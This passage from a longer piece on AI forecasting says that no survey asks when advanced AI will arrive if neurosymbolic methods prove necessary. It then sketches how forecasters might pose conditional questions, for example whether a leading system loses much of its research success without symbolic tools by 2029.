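No known survey or forecasting question asks when advanced AI will arrive if neurosymbolic AI works, or if it turns out to be necessary. The AAAI survey asked about the importance of symbolic methods but not about dates. In its section on reasoning, 76.9% of respondents considered it very important to integrate learning with reasoning. Müller and Bostrom didn't ask for a date for any particular approach either. The Metaculus questions about Marcus's tasks concern what AI will be able to do, by any method. The numbers in Marek's table are therefore illustrations, and there are no published expert estimates to replace them.

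An organiser seeking such an estimate would first have to settle the definition. One possible condition is that, at the end of 2029, the leading AI system's success rate on month-long research projects falls by more than half when testers remove its code interpreter, proof checker and other symbolic software. Experts could give the probability that this condition will be met, and then the probability of HLMI by 2040 if it is met and if it isn't. Their answers would show how much they think progress depends on symbolic tools, but not whether AI needs symbols in its basic design, since human researchers would also get much less done without computers.

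A second question could be whether the leading system will have a logical engine built into the model itself. Developers would have to publish enough about their designs for someone to judge the answer, which OpenAI did not do for the model behind its October results.
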